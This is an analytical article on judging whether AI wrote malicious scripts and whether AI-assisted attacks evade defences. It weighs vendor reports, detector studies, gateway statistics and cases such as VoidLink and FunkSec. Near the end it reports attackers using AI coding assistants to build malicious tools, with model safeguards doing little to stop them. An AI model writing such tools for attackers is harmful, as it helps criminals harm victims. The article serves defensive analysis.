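Counting comments to judge whether AI wrote a script can also mislead. In one early 2026 campaign, HP Wolf Security found a heavily obfuscated script padded with comments, probably to confuse scanners and slow down analysts. HP did not take these comments as a sign of AI. A tool that only measures the amount of commentary cannot distinguish padding from explanation, though an analyst who reads the comments usually can.

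A second sign is a template-like structure. One of the PureRAT loaders has eight numbered steps, status messages in Vietnamese and English, and a reminder to paste in the payload. Symantec treats all of this as evidence of AI. But the reminder could equally be a note the programmer left for later, or a seller's instruction to a buyer, which is Reutsky's alternative explanation for HP's script.

Symantec's findings partly counter the kit explanation. Its researchers found many variants of the scripts, and "huna", possibly the attacker's nickname, recurs in passwords and filenames. That looks more like someone developing their own tools than a customer using a finished product, but it does not show whether the developer used AI.

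Status messages alone are weak evidence that AI wrote a script, because anyone debugging a program has a reason to make it report its progress. HP Wolf Security found a PowerShell script that logged each step of a malware installation, and suggested that the attackers had added the logging during testing and left it in.

HP also counted the AsyncRAT scripts' function and variable names, which were in the author's native language, as a sign of AI. This is probably the weakest sign in that case, because a French-speaking programmer may choose French names just as an AI model may after a request in French. Language is more useful for locating an attacker. Symantec used the Vietnamese comments that way, together with passwords containing "dev.vn" and a name resembling a Hanoi district's.

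Emojis are stronger evidence that AI wrote the scripts. HP found them throughout the wallet stealer, and one PureRAT script has a tick and a flame in its comments. Symantec attributes AI models' use of emojis to their training on social platforms such as Reddit. Few programmers would add emojis to a script that victims were never meant to read. The wallet stealer's emojis are weaker evidence, because it posed as a consumer app and its author may have wanted it to look friendly.

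Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, its account of the June intrusion, gives the most signs that AI wrote the script. The script's title claimed that it was "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Huntress infers that the attacker kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code worked. The script tried five ways of finding the server that manages the victim's network directory, and the last still contained a placeholder server name.

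It also displayed its progress in four colours and produced a web page summarising the stolen data. Huntress suspects that the AI added this page as a helpful extra and the attacker simply accepted it.

The evidence does not prove that AI wrote the script, although Huntress calls it "undeniably AI-generated" and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* also presents AI authorship as a fact. A person selling a script on a forum might also advertise it as fully working. The leftover server name shows that the attacker did not adapt the script properly, but people make the same mistake with code from tutorials. The colours could also be a person's choice, since Huntress' own writer admits to liking them.

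The unnecessary web page and the five search methods are better evidence. A thief gains little from the web page, and a programmer would normally use only one or two search methods. AI is the most likely explanation for the combination. This case is stronger than the one HP published for the invoice script, which is based on comments and a tidy, adaptable layout.

Analysts also disagree about what AI-written code looks like. HP lists clean structure as a sign, while Huntress describes messy, over-engineered code. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes an earlier case in which the clues were misplaced comments and an unusual structure, and the script did not run. Both AI and people can write tidy or untidy code, and analysts who accept either as a sign of AI will find one in almost any script.

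### How much a comment should change the estimate

A sign is weaker evidence of AI if it also appears often in scripts that AI did not write. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose AI wrote 30% of malicious scripts. This starting estimate is called the prior. Suppose also that 60% of AI-written scripts have verbose comments, compared with 15% of the others. The probability that AI wrote a script with verbose comments is then:

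(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 ÷ 0.285 ≈ 63%

So the comments have roughly doubled the estimate. Now suppose that many attackers use kits with built-in instructions, so that 40% of the scripts AI did not write have comments too. The same calculation gives 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or about 39%. AI still writes as many scripts and comments them as often, but the comments now raise the estimate by only nine percentage points.

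Here are the same invented figures for 1,000 scripts:

| | AI-written | Other scripts, kits rare | Other scripts, kits common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose comments | 180 | 105 | 280 |
| No verbose comments | 120 | 595 | 420 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 700 |

The prior also matters. If AI wrote 60% of the scripts and kits were common, the probability that AI wrote a commented script would be about 69%. An analyst could then say that AI had probably written it, but mainly because AI wrote most scripts anyway. This may be the strongest argument for HP's reading of the invoice script, given how widely programmers now use AI. But HP's conclusion would then depend heavily on an assumption about attackers in general, which analysts cannot test by examining the script.

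An analyst who finds comments, a template layout and a placeholder may not have three separate reasons to suspect AI. A kit seller would have a reason to include all three, so finding them together may do little more to rule out a kit than finding one.

HP most needs a measured figure to replace the invented 15% or 40%. If it has kept malicious scripts from before AI coding tools became common, its researchers could count how many show the same signs. A low figure would strengthen HP's case considerably. Neither Reutsky nor MSSP Alert mentions such a check.

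### What automated detectors can tell

Researchers have tried to replace this kind of judgement with software. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small language model on AI-written code and another on human-written code. Their detector goes through a file one token (a short piece of text) at a time and compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each token. If the version trained on AI-written code consistently assigns higher probabilities, the file is more likely to be AI-written. The example with comments compared the same two kinds of probability, but the detector compares them for every token.

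The researchers set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files. At that setting, the best version caught about 48% of the files in which AI had written or substantially changed any part. In the invented example, it would flag about 145 of the 300 AI-written scripts and seven of the other 700. About 95% of its flags would be right, but it would miss more than half of the AI-written scripts.

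When Xu and colleagues removed comments, the share that a simpler version of the detector caught fell from 47% to 21%. Comments alone were enough to catch 23%. HP and Symantec are therefore right that comments contain evidence, but comments are also the easiest evidence to destroy, since an attacker can delete them all without changing what the script does.

The detector had particular trouble with files that mixed human and AI code. When AI had written the whole file, the detector scored roughly 50 points higher on a 100-point measure than a tool that labels every file human. When AI had only filled gaps in human-written code, it scored about 11 points higher. An attacker who asks AI to adapt a bought kit would produce something closer to a mixed file.

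Different versions of the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 whole files from projects created before 2022. When they judged individual lines, the false-alarm rate rose to about 17%. The rate also varied by programming language, and the worst was about ten times the overall rate. An analyst who highlights a few suspicious lines in a script is making a line-level judgment, where this detector was least reliable.

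These results come from ordinary software, not malware, and Xu and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on real-world performance. Their detector did much worse on code from unfamiliar sources. On an outside collection of human and AI code, one version caught 14.5% of the AI-involved files at the same false-alarm setting. After training on that collection, it caught 94%. Much of what the detector learns is apparently specific to how researchers assembled each collection. Nobody has a large set of malicious scripts with known authors to train it on.

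*AICD Bench* (2026) was a response to this problem. It argues that most researchers introduce a new detector together with a dataset suited to it, which makes results hard to compare. The benchmark contains two million samples from 77 AI models in nine programming languages. Xu and colleagues tested their detector and its competitors on the benchmark's basic human-or-AI task. Without further training, none caught more than about 16% of the AI code.

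Detectors can also mistake human code for AI code. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested three purpose-built detectors on solutions to 18 programming problems, each with one human-written answer and answers from seven AI tools. Two of the detectors labeled almost everything AI-generated. Their accuracy was 50%, but they are worse than guessing for this purpose because they would label nearly every human-written script as AI-generated.

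Djire also asked general-purpose AI models to judge the code. The best, GPT-5-mini, was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the code. When Djire told it to look first at features such as comments and names, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 77%. The same instruction helped Claude Sonnet 5, whose accuracy on ChatGPT's code rose from 71% to 94%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 18 human-written solutions, but anyone using an AI model as a judge would need to test the model and prompt first.

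This is a problem for one of Huntress' earlier cases. To support its judgement of the script that failed to run, Huntress said in 2025 that "AI-verification tooling" had flagged the script as machine-made. The flag could be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how often the tool also flags malicious scripts that people wrote.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, published in October 2025, reports high accuracy in using structural patterns to tell which AI model wrote a piece of JavaScript. This method could eventually be useful for infection scripts, since attackers often write them in that language. But identifying the model is a different task from deciding whether AI was involved at all. The researchers also say such work still needs to expand to other areas, including malware and obfuscated code.

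### VoidLink and the opposite error

In the invented example, 120 of the 300 AI-written scripts have no verbose comments, so an analyst who relied on such comments would miss them. Experts can also badly misjudge AI-assisted code that looks professional, as they did with VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for Linux systems.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes VoidLink as highly sophisticated, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. Check Point's researchers first concluded that a coordinated team had probably spent months building it, but they changed their minds after finding development files that the author had accidentally exposed. Their report *VoidLink* (2026) attributes the framework almost entirely to AI, probably working under one person's direction.

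According to SC Media, the exposed material included source code, documentation, work schedules and files generated by TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant. The developer had set the goals and asked the assistant for a development plan, which the assistant then followed when writing the code. *How AI built VoidLink malware in just seven days* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the plan covered 30 weeks of work and that the developer completed it in less than one.

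The researchers needed both these files and their own observations to work out what had happened. The plan in the files divided the work among several teams, so taken literally it would have supported the original theory. But Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) recounts that Check Point had been watching the malware develop and saw its abilities grow much faster than the schedule allowed.

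Unlike the malware in HP's report, VoidLink was a large project by a capable developer, and Check Point found it before anyone had used it in an attack. It is also a single case, so it can't establish how much other polished malware is AI-written. But it shows that experts can miss AI's involvement almost completely, so the lack of visible signs of AI in HP's other campaigns is not good evidence that people wrote their code.

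There is also a technical reason why HP might see AI mainly in scripts. Attackers distribute scripts as readable text, comments included, unless they obfuscate them. To make an ordinary program file, they usually compile the code, which converts it into a form the computer can run and discards the comments. Security Affairs' *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware* says that analysts cannot reliably distinguish AI-written from human-written code in compiled programs. Attackers could therefore be using AI just as much for loaders and payloads, even if HP finds fewer signs of it there.

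### What would settle the question

Records of how someone made the code are much better evidence than its style. Such records include the VoidLink files, an attacker's saved prompts, or an AI company's account records showing that a user requested and received the script. An investigator could then compare the AI's answer with the code on the victim's PC. A close match would be convincing even if the script had no comments or emojis.

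McArdle told ITPro that Trend Micro had seen criminals discussing vibe coding on criminal forums. These discussions are good evidence that some criminals use AI to write code, which is a reason to think it more likely, before examining a script, that AI wrote it. They cannot show that AI wrote a particular script unless someone in the discussion shares it.

For the invoice campaign, HP could also look for the script on the forums where attackers buy their components. If a seller had offered the same code before the campaign began, Reutsky's kit explanation would be much stronger, although the seller might still have used AI. If HP found the script in only one campaign, with no sign of a sale, it would be more likely that AI wrote it for that campaign.

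A match in an AI company's records would show that AI produced the code, but the lack of a match would not rule it out. The attacker might have used another company's model, or an open one running on their own computer, where no outside company would have a record of the conversation.

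## Do AI-assisted attacks get past defences more often?

They may, but none of the published figures shows it. HP's 14% covers all malicious emails and doesn't count those written with AI's help separately. Two other companies studied malware linked to AI, and their results seem to conflict. Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks' software detected every such file it encountered on customers' PCs, while Arctic Wolf, which sells security monitoring, reports that signature-based antivirus missed 39% of the files it collected. Neither company ran the same test on ordinary malware, so neither can show whether AI makes a difference.

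### What HP's 14% measures

The 14% figure covers only email threats. Email carried 58% of the threats Sure Click caught in late 2025, so emails known to have passed a gateway made up about 8% of all threats caught (0.58 × 0.14 ≈ 0.08).

The 14% figure depends partly on how many customers use an email gateway and how well HP can tell whether a gateway scanned an email, neither of which has anything to do with the attackers' skill. A malicious email that reaches a PC has got past any filters in its way, so the share might be expected to be close to 100%. The other 86% presumably includes emails to accounts with no gateway, emails that a gateway held back but someone released, and emails for which HP has no record of a scan.

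Besides leaving out attacks that gateways stopped, the sample is selective in two other ways. Companies that buy HP's product and agree to share their telemetry probably take more care over security than most. Sure Click isolates a file or link when a user opens it, so the count is unlikely to include malicious emails that everyone ignored. The sample therefore favours attacks with persuasive lures.

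The 14% also doesn't measure how well the antivirus software on the PC would have done. An email can pass the gateway and still trigger an antivirus alert when the user opens the attachment.

HP's press release, which Pipeline carried, included both the 14% and a claim that attacks were "slipping past enterprise defenses". Digital IT News went further in its headline, *HP Threat Insights Report Shows AI Attacks Evade Defenses*, which made AI the reason. But in the one campaign where HP reported signs of AI, the gateway probably never scanned the code in question. The email carried only a PDF with a link, and the scripts arrived after the victim clicked. Some gateways follow links and might have found the JavaScript file, but a gateway that checked only the message had no script to scan. The script's style can therefore hardly have helped the email get through, whether or not AI wrote it.

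The same is true of the wallet stealer in HP's June 2026 edition. The victim downloaded it from a file-sharing service, so it isn't an email threat. HP's evidence of AI use and its evasion figure mostly concern different parts of the attack.

### Nine quarters of the same figure

HP has published this measure for years, long enough to look for a trend. The figures below come from its own releases, including HP (2025), and from press coverage that reported or reprinted them. That coverage includes Digitalisation World's *Cyber Ad-versaries using analytics to measure "Victims per Click"*, Irish Tech News, *Captchas being used to spread malware, HP warns* and, for the most recent quarter, Lagonsin's (2026) *HP warns of AI lures & QR phishing targeting crypto*. HP gives each figure as a minimum.

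| Quarter | Email threats that had passed a gateway | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 14% | Digitalisation World |
| January–March 2024 | 12% | Irish Tech News |
| July–September 2024 | 11% | HP |
| October–December 2024 | 11% | *Captchas being used to spread malware* |
| April–June 2025 | 13% | HP |
| July–September 2025 | 11% | Digital IT News |
| October–December 2025 | 14% | Keypoint Intelligence |
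| January–March 2026 | 11% | HP Wolf Security |
| April–June 2026 | 10% | Lagonsin |

The share of email threats known to have passed a gateway shows no upward trend. It averages about 12%, and the 14% in HP's "vibe-hacking" report only matches the level of two years earlier. Email carried 75% of threats in late 2023, so these emails made up more than 10% of everything Sure Click caught then, compared with 8% in late 2025. The latest figure is the lowest, and it comes from a period when attackers had better AI tools than ever.

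The share of email threats that had passed a gateway rose from 11% to 14% in late 2025 mostly because other email threats fell as a share of all threats. According to Keypoint Intelligence, Reutsky's employer, email fell from roughly 67% of all threats in the third quarter to 58% in the fourth. Out of every 1,000 threats, emails that had passed a gateway therefore rose only from about 74 to 81, while other email threats fell from about 596 to 499.

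AI could be having a modest effect even though the series is flat, because the measure is too imprecise to detect one. Suppose that 11 of every 100 email threats had passed a gateway without AI, that attackers then used AI in a tenth of malicious emails, and that it doubled those emails' chance of getting through. HP's figure would rise by only about one point, and it often moves by two or three points with no obvious cause. Gateways may also have improved over the period, which would hide any gain that attackers made.

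Small changes also shouldn't be given much weight because HP's published figures have been inconsistent. Its releases give a running total of the attachments, web pages and downloads that customers have opened in isolation. The total was over 40 billion in the release for early 2024, over 65 billion in the one for the third quarter of that year, and over 55 billion a year later. A running total can't fall, so HP must have changed or corrected its method. HP Wolf Security says the total is based on assumptions from an internal analysis. The gateway figure may be more reliable, but HP's June 2026 edition gives it as a percentage without the number of emails behind it, so outsiders can't work out its margin of error.

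### What gets past email filters

Independent tests give a better idea of how well gateways work, because the tester knows about every message sent, including those a filter blocked. The security-testing company Virus Bulletin runs one every quarter. In Răileanu and Luca (2026), *VBSpam email security comparative review*, nine of the ten full commercial products in the published results earned one of the company's two awards. Bitdefender's product caught all the emails carrying malware and 99.970% of the phishing emails, and blocked no legitimate mail.

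That result is compatible with HP's 14%, because HP counts only what reaches a PC. A filter this good would still let through 300 out of a million phishing emails.

The published results probably make filters as a whole look better than they are. About half of the products took the test privately, and a company whose product does badly has a reason to test privately. Virus Bulletin also takes some of its test mail from feeds such as Project Honey Pot, which collects spam at addresses set up as traps. This spam is mostly sent in bulk, so a filter that scores well may not catch an email written for one company's accounts department.

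None of the difficult emails that Răileanu and Luca describe had a malicious attachment. One was a German reminder about an unpaid invoice, sent through Amazon's email service. It passed the check that a message comes from the domain it names, but a dishonest sender who controls the domain can pass that check too. The link led to a page that examined the visitor's browser and time zone before sending them on to OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. An automated scanner that visited the page could easily have seen only harmless filler.

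Another email, in Romanian, posed as a bank's notice that customers had to renew their consent to online banking. Its link gave the server's numeric address in an unusual long format that simple filters may fail to recognise as a web address. When the testers followed the link, it led to Google, perhaps because the attackers had taken down the fake bank page or were hiding it from unwanted visitors.

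Neither trick depends on who wrote the code. The same is true of the methods in the most recent campaigns HP reported, which *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes. Some attackers used HTML smuggling, in which the victim's browser assembles the malicious file from pieces inside a web page, so the gateway never handles the finished file. Others put a QR code in a PDF and asked the recipient to scan it with a phone, which usually has fewer protections than a work PC. In early 2026, HP Wolf Security also found attackers shutting out automated scanners by placing malware behind a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from programs.

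AI could still help attackers write the email. A language model makes it easier to produce a fluent reminder in German or a plausible bank notice in Romanian, and if an email has no attachment, a filter can judge little except its wording, sender and links. Writing messages may be the main way AI helps attacks get past gateways. But Răileanu and Luca do not report any sign that AI wrote these messages, and HP's finding was about scripts.

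### Unit 42's twelve files

Unit 42's study concerns the next line of defence, the security software on the PC. The researchers collected 405 files from their own malware-analysis service, the public malware database VirusTotal and published research. They identified each file by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. They then searched for those hashes in records from customers' PCs that ran Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' security software, between December 2024 and June 2025.

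Unit 42 found 12 of the 405, and all 12 had triggered alerts. It found 15 to 20 in a similar search of files that customers' systems had sent for automated analysis. From this, it concludes that about 97% of AI-enabled malware exists only in research collections and test systems.

Some of the evidence for that conclusion is good. Many of the files were set to attack only the computer they ran on or private test networks. Some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could withdraw the money. Other files arrived several times from the same organisation during office hours, which suggests a security team testing its own defences.

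But a file that did not appear among one company's customers in seven months may have reached someone else's. Unit 42 also gives no creation dates for most of the 405 files, and any made after June 2025 could not have appeared. There is also no figure for ordinary malware to compare with the 3%. Public databases hold huge numbers of malicious files, and perhaps only a small share of those would appear on Cortex customers' PCs either. SecurityWeek's headline, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, therefore overstates the findings, since the study didn't measure the success rate of AI-assisted malware or compare it with anything.

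Searching by hash is also a poor way to find the kind of attack HP described. If an attacker has AI write a new script for each campaign, or just fills new details into a template, every version has a different hash. Unit 42 could find a script only if someone had already collected that exact version and connected it with AI. This method is therefore most likely to miss one-off scripts, which should worry defenders most.

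Twelve detections out of twelve is also weak evidence that Cortex rarely misses such files. If it missed 22% of them, it would still catch twelve in a row about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with any miss rate up to about 22%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 detections in a row.

The 22% figure is valid only if the 12 files were independent of one another, and they weren't. Seven were versions of a single ransomware program, FunkSec, which its developer built in the first six days of January 2025. Software that recognises one version is likely to recognise the rest. If we count each of the five malware families once, the result is five detections out of five, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 45%.

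The 12 also vary in their connection to AI. Several researchers have judged that AI helped to write FunkSec. Unit 42 adds that the release of seven FunkSec versions in six days suggests AI, although a programmer can easily rebuild a program several times in a day. Unit 42 included another of the 12, a disguised system file, because it had arrived alongside lures with AI branding. Another was the Oyster backdoor, which HP found behind the fake Teams site. Unit 42's sample came in a fake Dropbox installer, and its remarks about AI there concern how attackers produce such installers in general. The study is mainly evidence that Cortex recognised one AI-assisted ransomware program, from a time when AI models wrote much worse code than they do now.

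A product's own records also can't show what the product never detected. Unit 42 partly avoided this problem by starting from a list of files instead of a list of alerts. Cortex records files on a PC as well as alerts about them, so the search could in principle have found a listed file that had raised no alert. It could not have found malware that nobody had noticed, because that malware would not have been on the list.

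The most informative case is a fake recipe app called Recipe Lister, which reached more than 50 organisations. Its valid-looking digital signature at first kept the security software from flagging it. Suspicion then arose because few programs at those organisations came from the same signer and the file's contents were almost perfectly random, which suggested compression or encryption. The software reached its final verdict after sending the file for analysis in a test environment. According to Unit 42, the app never ran on a protected PC. The layered defence worked although one layer failed, but the outcome depended on the later checks finishing in time.

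### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories using YARA rules, which are patterns for finding files with particular text or structure. The rules matched signs of AI use, such as emojis in code, more comments than code, and leftover source citations like those chatbots add after searching the web. They flagged 22,331 files. At the time of collection, signature-based antivirus had flagged none of the malicious content in 39% of them (about 8,700).

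These are the kind of files HP described, and more than a third went undetected. But a file with no detections may be new malware or not malware at all, so this is weaker support for HP than it looks. Nearly a third of the matches came from a rule that flags emojis in batch files, a simple type of Windows script, and a harmless script that a hobbyist got from a chatbot could easily match it. Researchers and curious users also upload such files to repositories. Arctic Wolf's analysts examined 92 files by hand, but they chose them for variety and interest, not at random, so the sample can't show how many of the 8,700 were dangerous.

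Several of the Python scripts could not have harmed anyone. They tried to load Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing program, as if it were a Python library, and crashed before doing anything malicious. If an antivirus program ignores a script like that, no attack has got past it.

The 39% figure could also be too low, because it counts only the files that every antivirus engine missed. Arctic Wolf reports that 16% of the files had 40 or more detections, which implies that several dozen engines scanned each file. The remaining 45% had between one and 39 detections. A company normally relies on one or two engines, which may have been among those that missed the file.

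Arctic Wolf takes the 39% as a sign that much of this malware is new in structure, but the study doesn't compare it with new malware that people wrote, which would also evade many signatures on its first day. WatchGuard's figure, that 23% of the malware its products caught had evaded signatures, can't serve as the comparison. WatchGuard counted confirmed malware that one company's signatures missed, while Arctic Wolf counted suspicious files that dozens of engines missed, so the difference between 39% and 23% could come entirely from the methods.

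Arctic Wolf also tested some of the samples in a laboratory. Its endpoint product blocked "the majority" before they could run, and its other tools detected many of the rest by their behaviour. It gives no numbers for this test. The company markets a product as an alternative to signatures, so it has a reason to publish both the high miss rate for signatures and the good result for its own software.

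### How both results can be true

A script that AI writes anew for each attack can evade signatures but still be detected by its behaviour. In Arctic Wolf's laboratory, the telltale behaviours were scheduling tasks, inserting code into other programs, and contacting chat services such as Discord and Telegram. If Unit 42's customers had relied on signatures alone, Unit 42's result might have been closer to Arctic Wolf's.

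Attackers do not need AI to produce many versions of a file, either. In the invoice campaigns that HP caught between April and June 2026, the attackers hid malware in images. Pogorelec reports that a search of VirusTotal found about 400 different images over three months. Each has its own hash, so a list of known bad files would have done little to stop a new one. The search still found them because it matched images by how they looked, so looser matching may catch changed files that exact matching misses.

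AI could still make a difference at a company that has behavioural detection. Suppose signatures miss 39% of AI-assisted malware and 25% of other malware, and behavioural detection stops 95% of what is left, regardless of who wrote it (the 25% and 95% are invented). Then 1.95% of AI-assisted malware would get through, compared with 1.25% of other malware.

| | AI-assisted | Other malware |
|---|---|---|
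| Malicious files | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by signatures | 3,900 | 2,500 |
| Missed by behavioural detection as well | 195 | 125 |

In this example, behavioural detection catches both kinds equally well, as Unit 42 argues. AI-assisted malware still gets through about one and a half times as often, because more of it reaches the last layer. But if signatures also missed 39% of the other malware, the two columns would be identical. The answer depends on how often signatures miss comparable malware written without AI, which neither study measured.

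The example also shows why HP and Unit 42 can emphasise different things about the same situation. Behavioural detection cuts the gap between the two groups from 1,400 files to 70, which is a good reason to call existing defences adequate, but it still leaves 320 infections, so there is also good reason to want further protection behind them.

### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by asking programmers and AI models to write scripts for the same tasks, such as downloading a file and starting it in memory, then comparing how often each set gets past defences. The file could be harmless, so nobody would need to create working malware. Researchers would also know who or what wrote each script, which is uncertain for every sample from a real attack.

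The two sets would have to match in everything else that affects detection, including the mix of programming languages, the amount of obfuscation and the method of delivery. No script could have appeared in a public database beforehand, because security companies write signatures for what they find there. A third set, in which AI adapts scripts from a criminal kit, would be closer to what HP may have found in the invoice campaign.

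The researchers would then send every script through the same defences on the same day and record the results for the gateway, signature detection and behavioural detection separately. They would also need to record how long each detection took, since an infostealer may finish copying passwords before it is detected. Repeating the test a week later would show how quickly signature detection improves.

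This would take far more than 12 samples. If defences missed 10% of one set and 20% of the other, the researchers would need about 200 scripts in each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10% and 15%, they would need nearly 700 in each.

A test of single scripts would still miss part of HP's argument. Ian Pratt argues that attackers can make new variants faster than detection can adapt, which could be true even if each variant is no harder to catch than a script a person wrote. To test that, researchers could give programmers, some with AI and some without, an hour to get a script past a particular product, revising it after each failure. If those with AI succeeded more often, AI would be helping attacks evade detection through speed alone.

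Security companies could partly answer this question with data they already have. Arctic Wolf could compare the files its rules flagged with unflagged files from the same repositories, months and languages. It could confirm which files in each group are malicious and count how many of those had no detections. HP could report its gateway figure separately for emails whose later stages showed signs of AI.

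Uncertainty about which scripts are AI-written would make either count less accurate. Suppose that defences miss 20% of AI-written scripts and 10% of others. If only 60% of the scripts that analysts label as AI-written actually are, and 20% of the rest are too, the measured rates would be 16% and 12%, a gap of four percentage points instead of the real ten.

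## Does AI change who attacks and how often?

AI has probably made existing attackers faster, and it has helped some people with weak programming skills build tools they could not have written alone. In a few well-documented cases, it has let capable attackers do the work of a team. None of this shows that HP's customers faced more attacks in late 2025 because of AI.

Reports about AI and crime often merge three separate claims about how AI helps attackers. If AI only makes existing attackers faster, the same people run more campaigns. If it lets unskilled people attack, there are more attackers. If it makes skilled attackers more capable, the worst attacks get worse, even if their number stays the same.

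A count of attacks cannot show whether more people are attacking or the same people are attacking more often. Suppose 1,000 attackers run four campaigns a year each, and the total then rises from 4,000 to 4,800. Perhaps 200 newcomers joined, also running four campaigns each, or perhaps the original 1,000 now average 4.8. Researchers need evidence about the attackers themselves to tell which.

### What cheap kits already did

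HP's report also describes flat-pack malware parts, which could explain cheap, fast attacks without AI. According to the press release that Digital IT News carried, these parts let attackers "quickly build, customize, and scale campaigns with minimal effort". HP credits AI with much the same benefits. Buying a kit of these parts also offers the speed and low cost that Holland said many attackers were choosing over quality.

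Reutsky likewise says that reusable parts let attackers expand without much technical investment, and that AI coding assistants let inexperienced attackers build working infection chains. Both could be true, but if beginners could already buy the middle of the chain on a forum, AI could add less to what they were able to do.

In an example with invented figures, an attacker spends $400 on hosting and mailing, $150 on components, and $200 on one infection script, which takes a programmer eight hours to write at $25 an hour.

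| | Script written by hand | Script bought ready-made | Script written with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and mailing | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Components | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Script | $200 | $50 | $25 |
| Total | $750 | $600 | $575 |

Using AI to write the script makes a campaign 23% cheaper than writing it by hand, but only 4% cheaper than buying one. An attacker with $3,000 could run four campaigns with handwritten scripts, five with bought ones, or five with AI-written ones and have $125 left over. Even if the AI were free, it would save only $50 per campaign over a bought script, because most of the money is spent on other things.

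AI saves an attacker more money if they want many different scripts, perhaps because security companies have already catalogued the one on sale. Ten bought scripts would cost $500. If AI wrote the first for $25 and nine variations for $5 each, the scripts would cost $70 and the whole campaign would cost $620 instead of $1,050, a saving of 41%. A cheap obfuscation tool could also produce variations, though, which would reduce the saving from using AI.

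The example also assumes that AI affects only the script. If AI also made mailing or the lure cheaper, it would save more than any script kit could.

Kits can also include AI. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a phishing service with built-in language models that sort through a victim's stolen email and draft fraudulent payment requests in the victim's style. Researchers who examined the service judged with high confidence that AI had also written its software. Customers benefit from both uses of AI without needing to write a prompt or know anything about AI, so a survey of which criminals "use AI" could easily miss them.

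### The same attackers, working faster

The ransomware group FunkSec is a popular example of speed. Its developer took six days to build the seven versions in Unit 42's study. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) also describes new versions appearing only days apart, and concludes that an inexperienced author in Algeria probably had AI's help. The comments in the group's published scripts are in perfect English, which is stronger evidence of AI help because its members wrote very basic English elsewhere.

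FunkSec's ransomware was not good, however. It called its encryption routine from five places, although ransomware normally has to start encrypting a victim's files only once. One of those calls used the fixed value "RansomwarePassword123". Some of the seven versions may have been repairs rather than improvements.

FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. This is poor evidence that AI led to more attacks. Some of the data the group claimed to have stolen came from earlier leaks by political hackers, so nobody knows how many of the victims were real. The seven versions also date from January 2025, after those claims, although an early prototype existed by mid-December.

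Most attackers seem to use AI to save time on more ordinary tasks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Some asked for charts of who works in a large company's finance or security department, which would help them write a convincing lure. This kind of help leaves no trace in the malware, so HP could not have seen it in a script.

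Google also saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed so much material without AI. At this scale, working faster also starts to make attackers more capable, because with enough tested exploits they can choose one that fits the victim.

Recorded Future rates malware that uses AI on a maturity scale. Most of what it saw in the first half of 2026 was in the stages it calls experimentation, adoption and optimisation. In those stages, a person runs the operation and AI helps with a particular task, such as writing code or keeping malware on a phone. From this, Recorded Future concludes that AI mostly adds to existing methods.

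Its malware counts fit that conclusion. AsyncRAT, which HP found behind the Bancolombia lure, was the malware family most often submitted to Recorded Future's analysis service. XWorm, one of the payloads in the fake invoice campaign, was in the top ten in the first halves of both 2025 and 2026. This pattern would appear if attackers were using AI to deliver old malware faster, but also if AI made little difference to them.

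Nobody has timed the same criminals preparing similar campaigns with and without AI, so any time saved is unmeasured. The case that AI speeds up their work depends on examples and on attackers' evident willingness to keep using the tools.

### Beginners and people with half the skills

Cisco Talos collected coding-assistant logs and related files from attackers' computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, and published its analysis in August 2026. The attackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios. The material shows what the attackers asked for and often what the AI did next.

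However, the logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and Talos describes its collection only as "a significant corpus". The study can therefore show what some attackers do with AI, but not what share of attackers are beginners.

Talos found that people mainly used AI to write malicious software, run criminal operations on a larger scale, and look for software flaws. Many looked for flaws, sometimes to collect the rewards companies pay for reporting them, so not everyone in the study was necessarily a criminal. The models' safeguards did little to stop most of these users.

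Four of the cases show how a user's existing skill shaped the result:

| User | What they brought | What AI supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming, but apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs | The program | A basic tool that the user struggled to fix |
| Bulk emailer | Good knowledge of email delivery, weaker programming | A mailing platform for tens of millions of addresses | Constant faults, and Gmail began limiting the mail |
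| Credential thief | Experience of running large scans, modest programming | Tools based on published research | Data from 54 targets, out of an input list of 9,180 |
| Security tester, possibly working without permission | Some testing experience, weaker programming | Tools, commands and a draft report | About 1.9 million password guesses, with no successful login |

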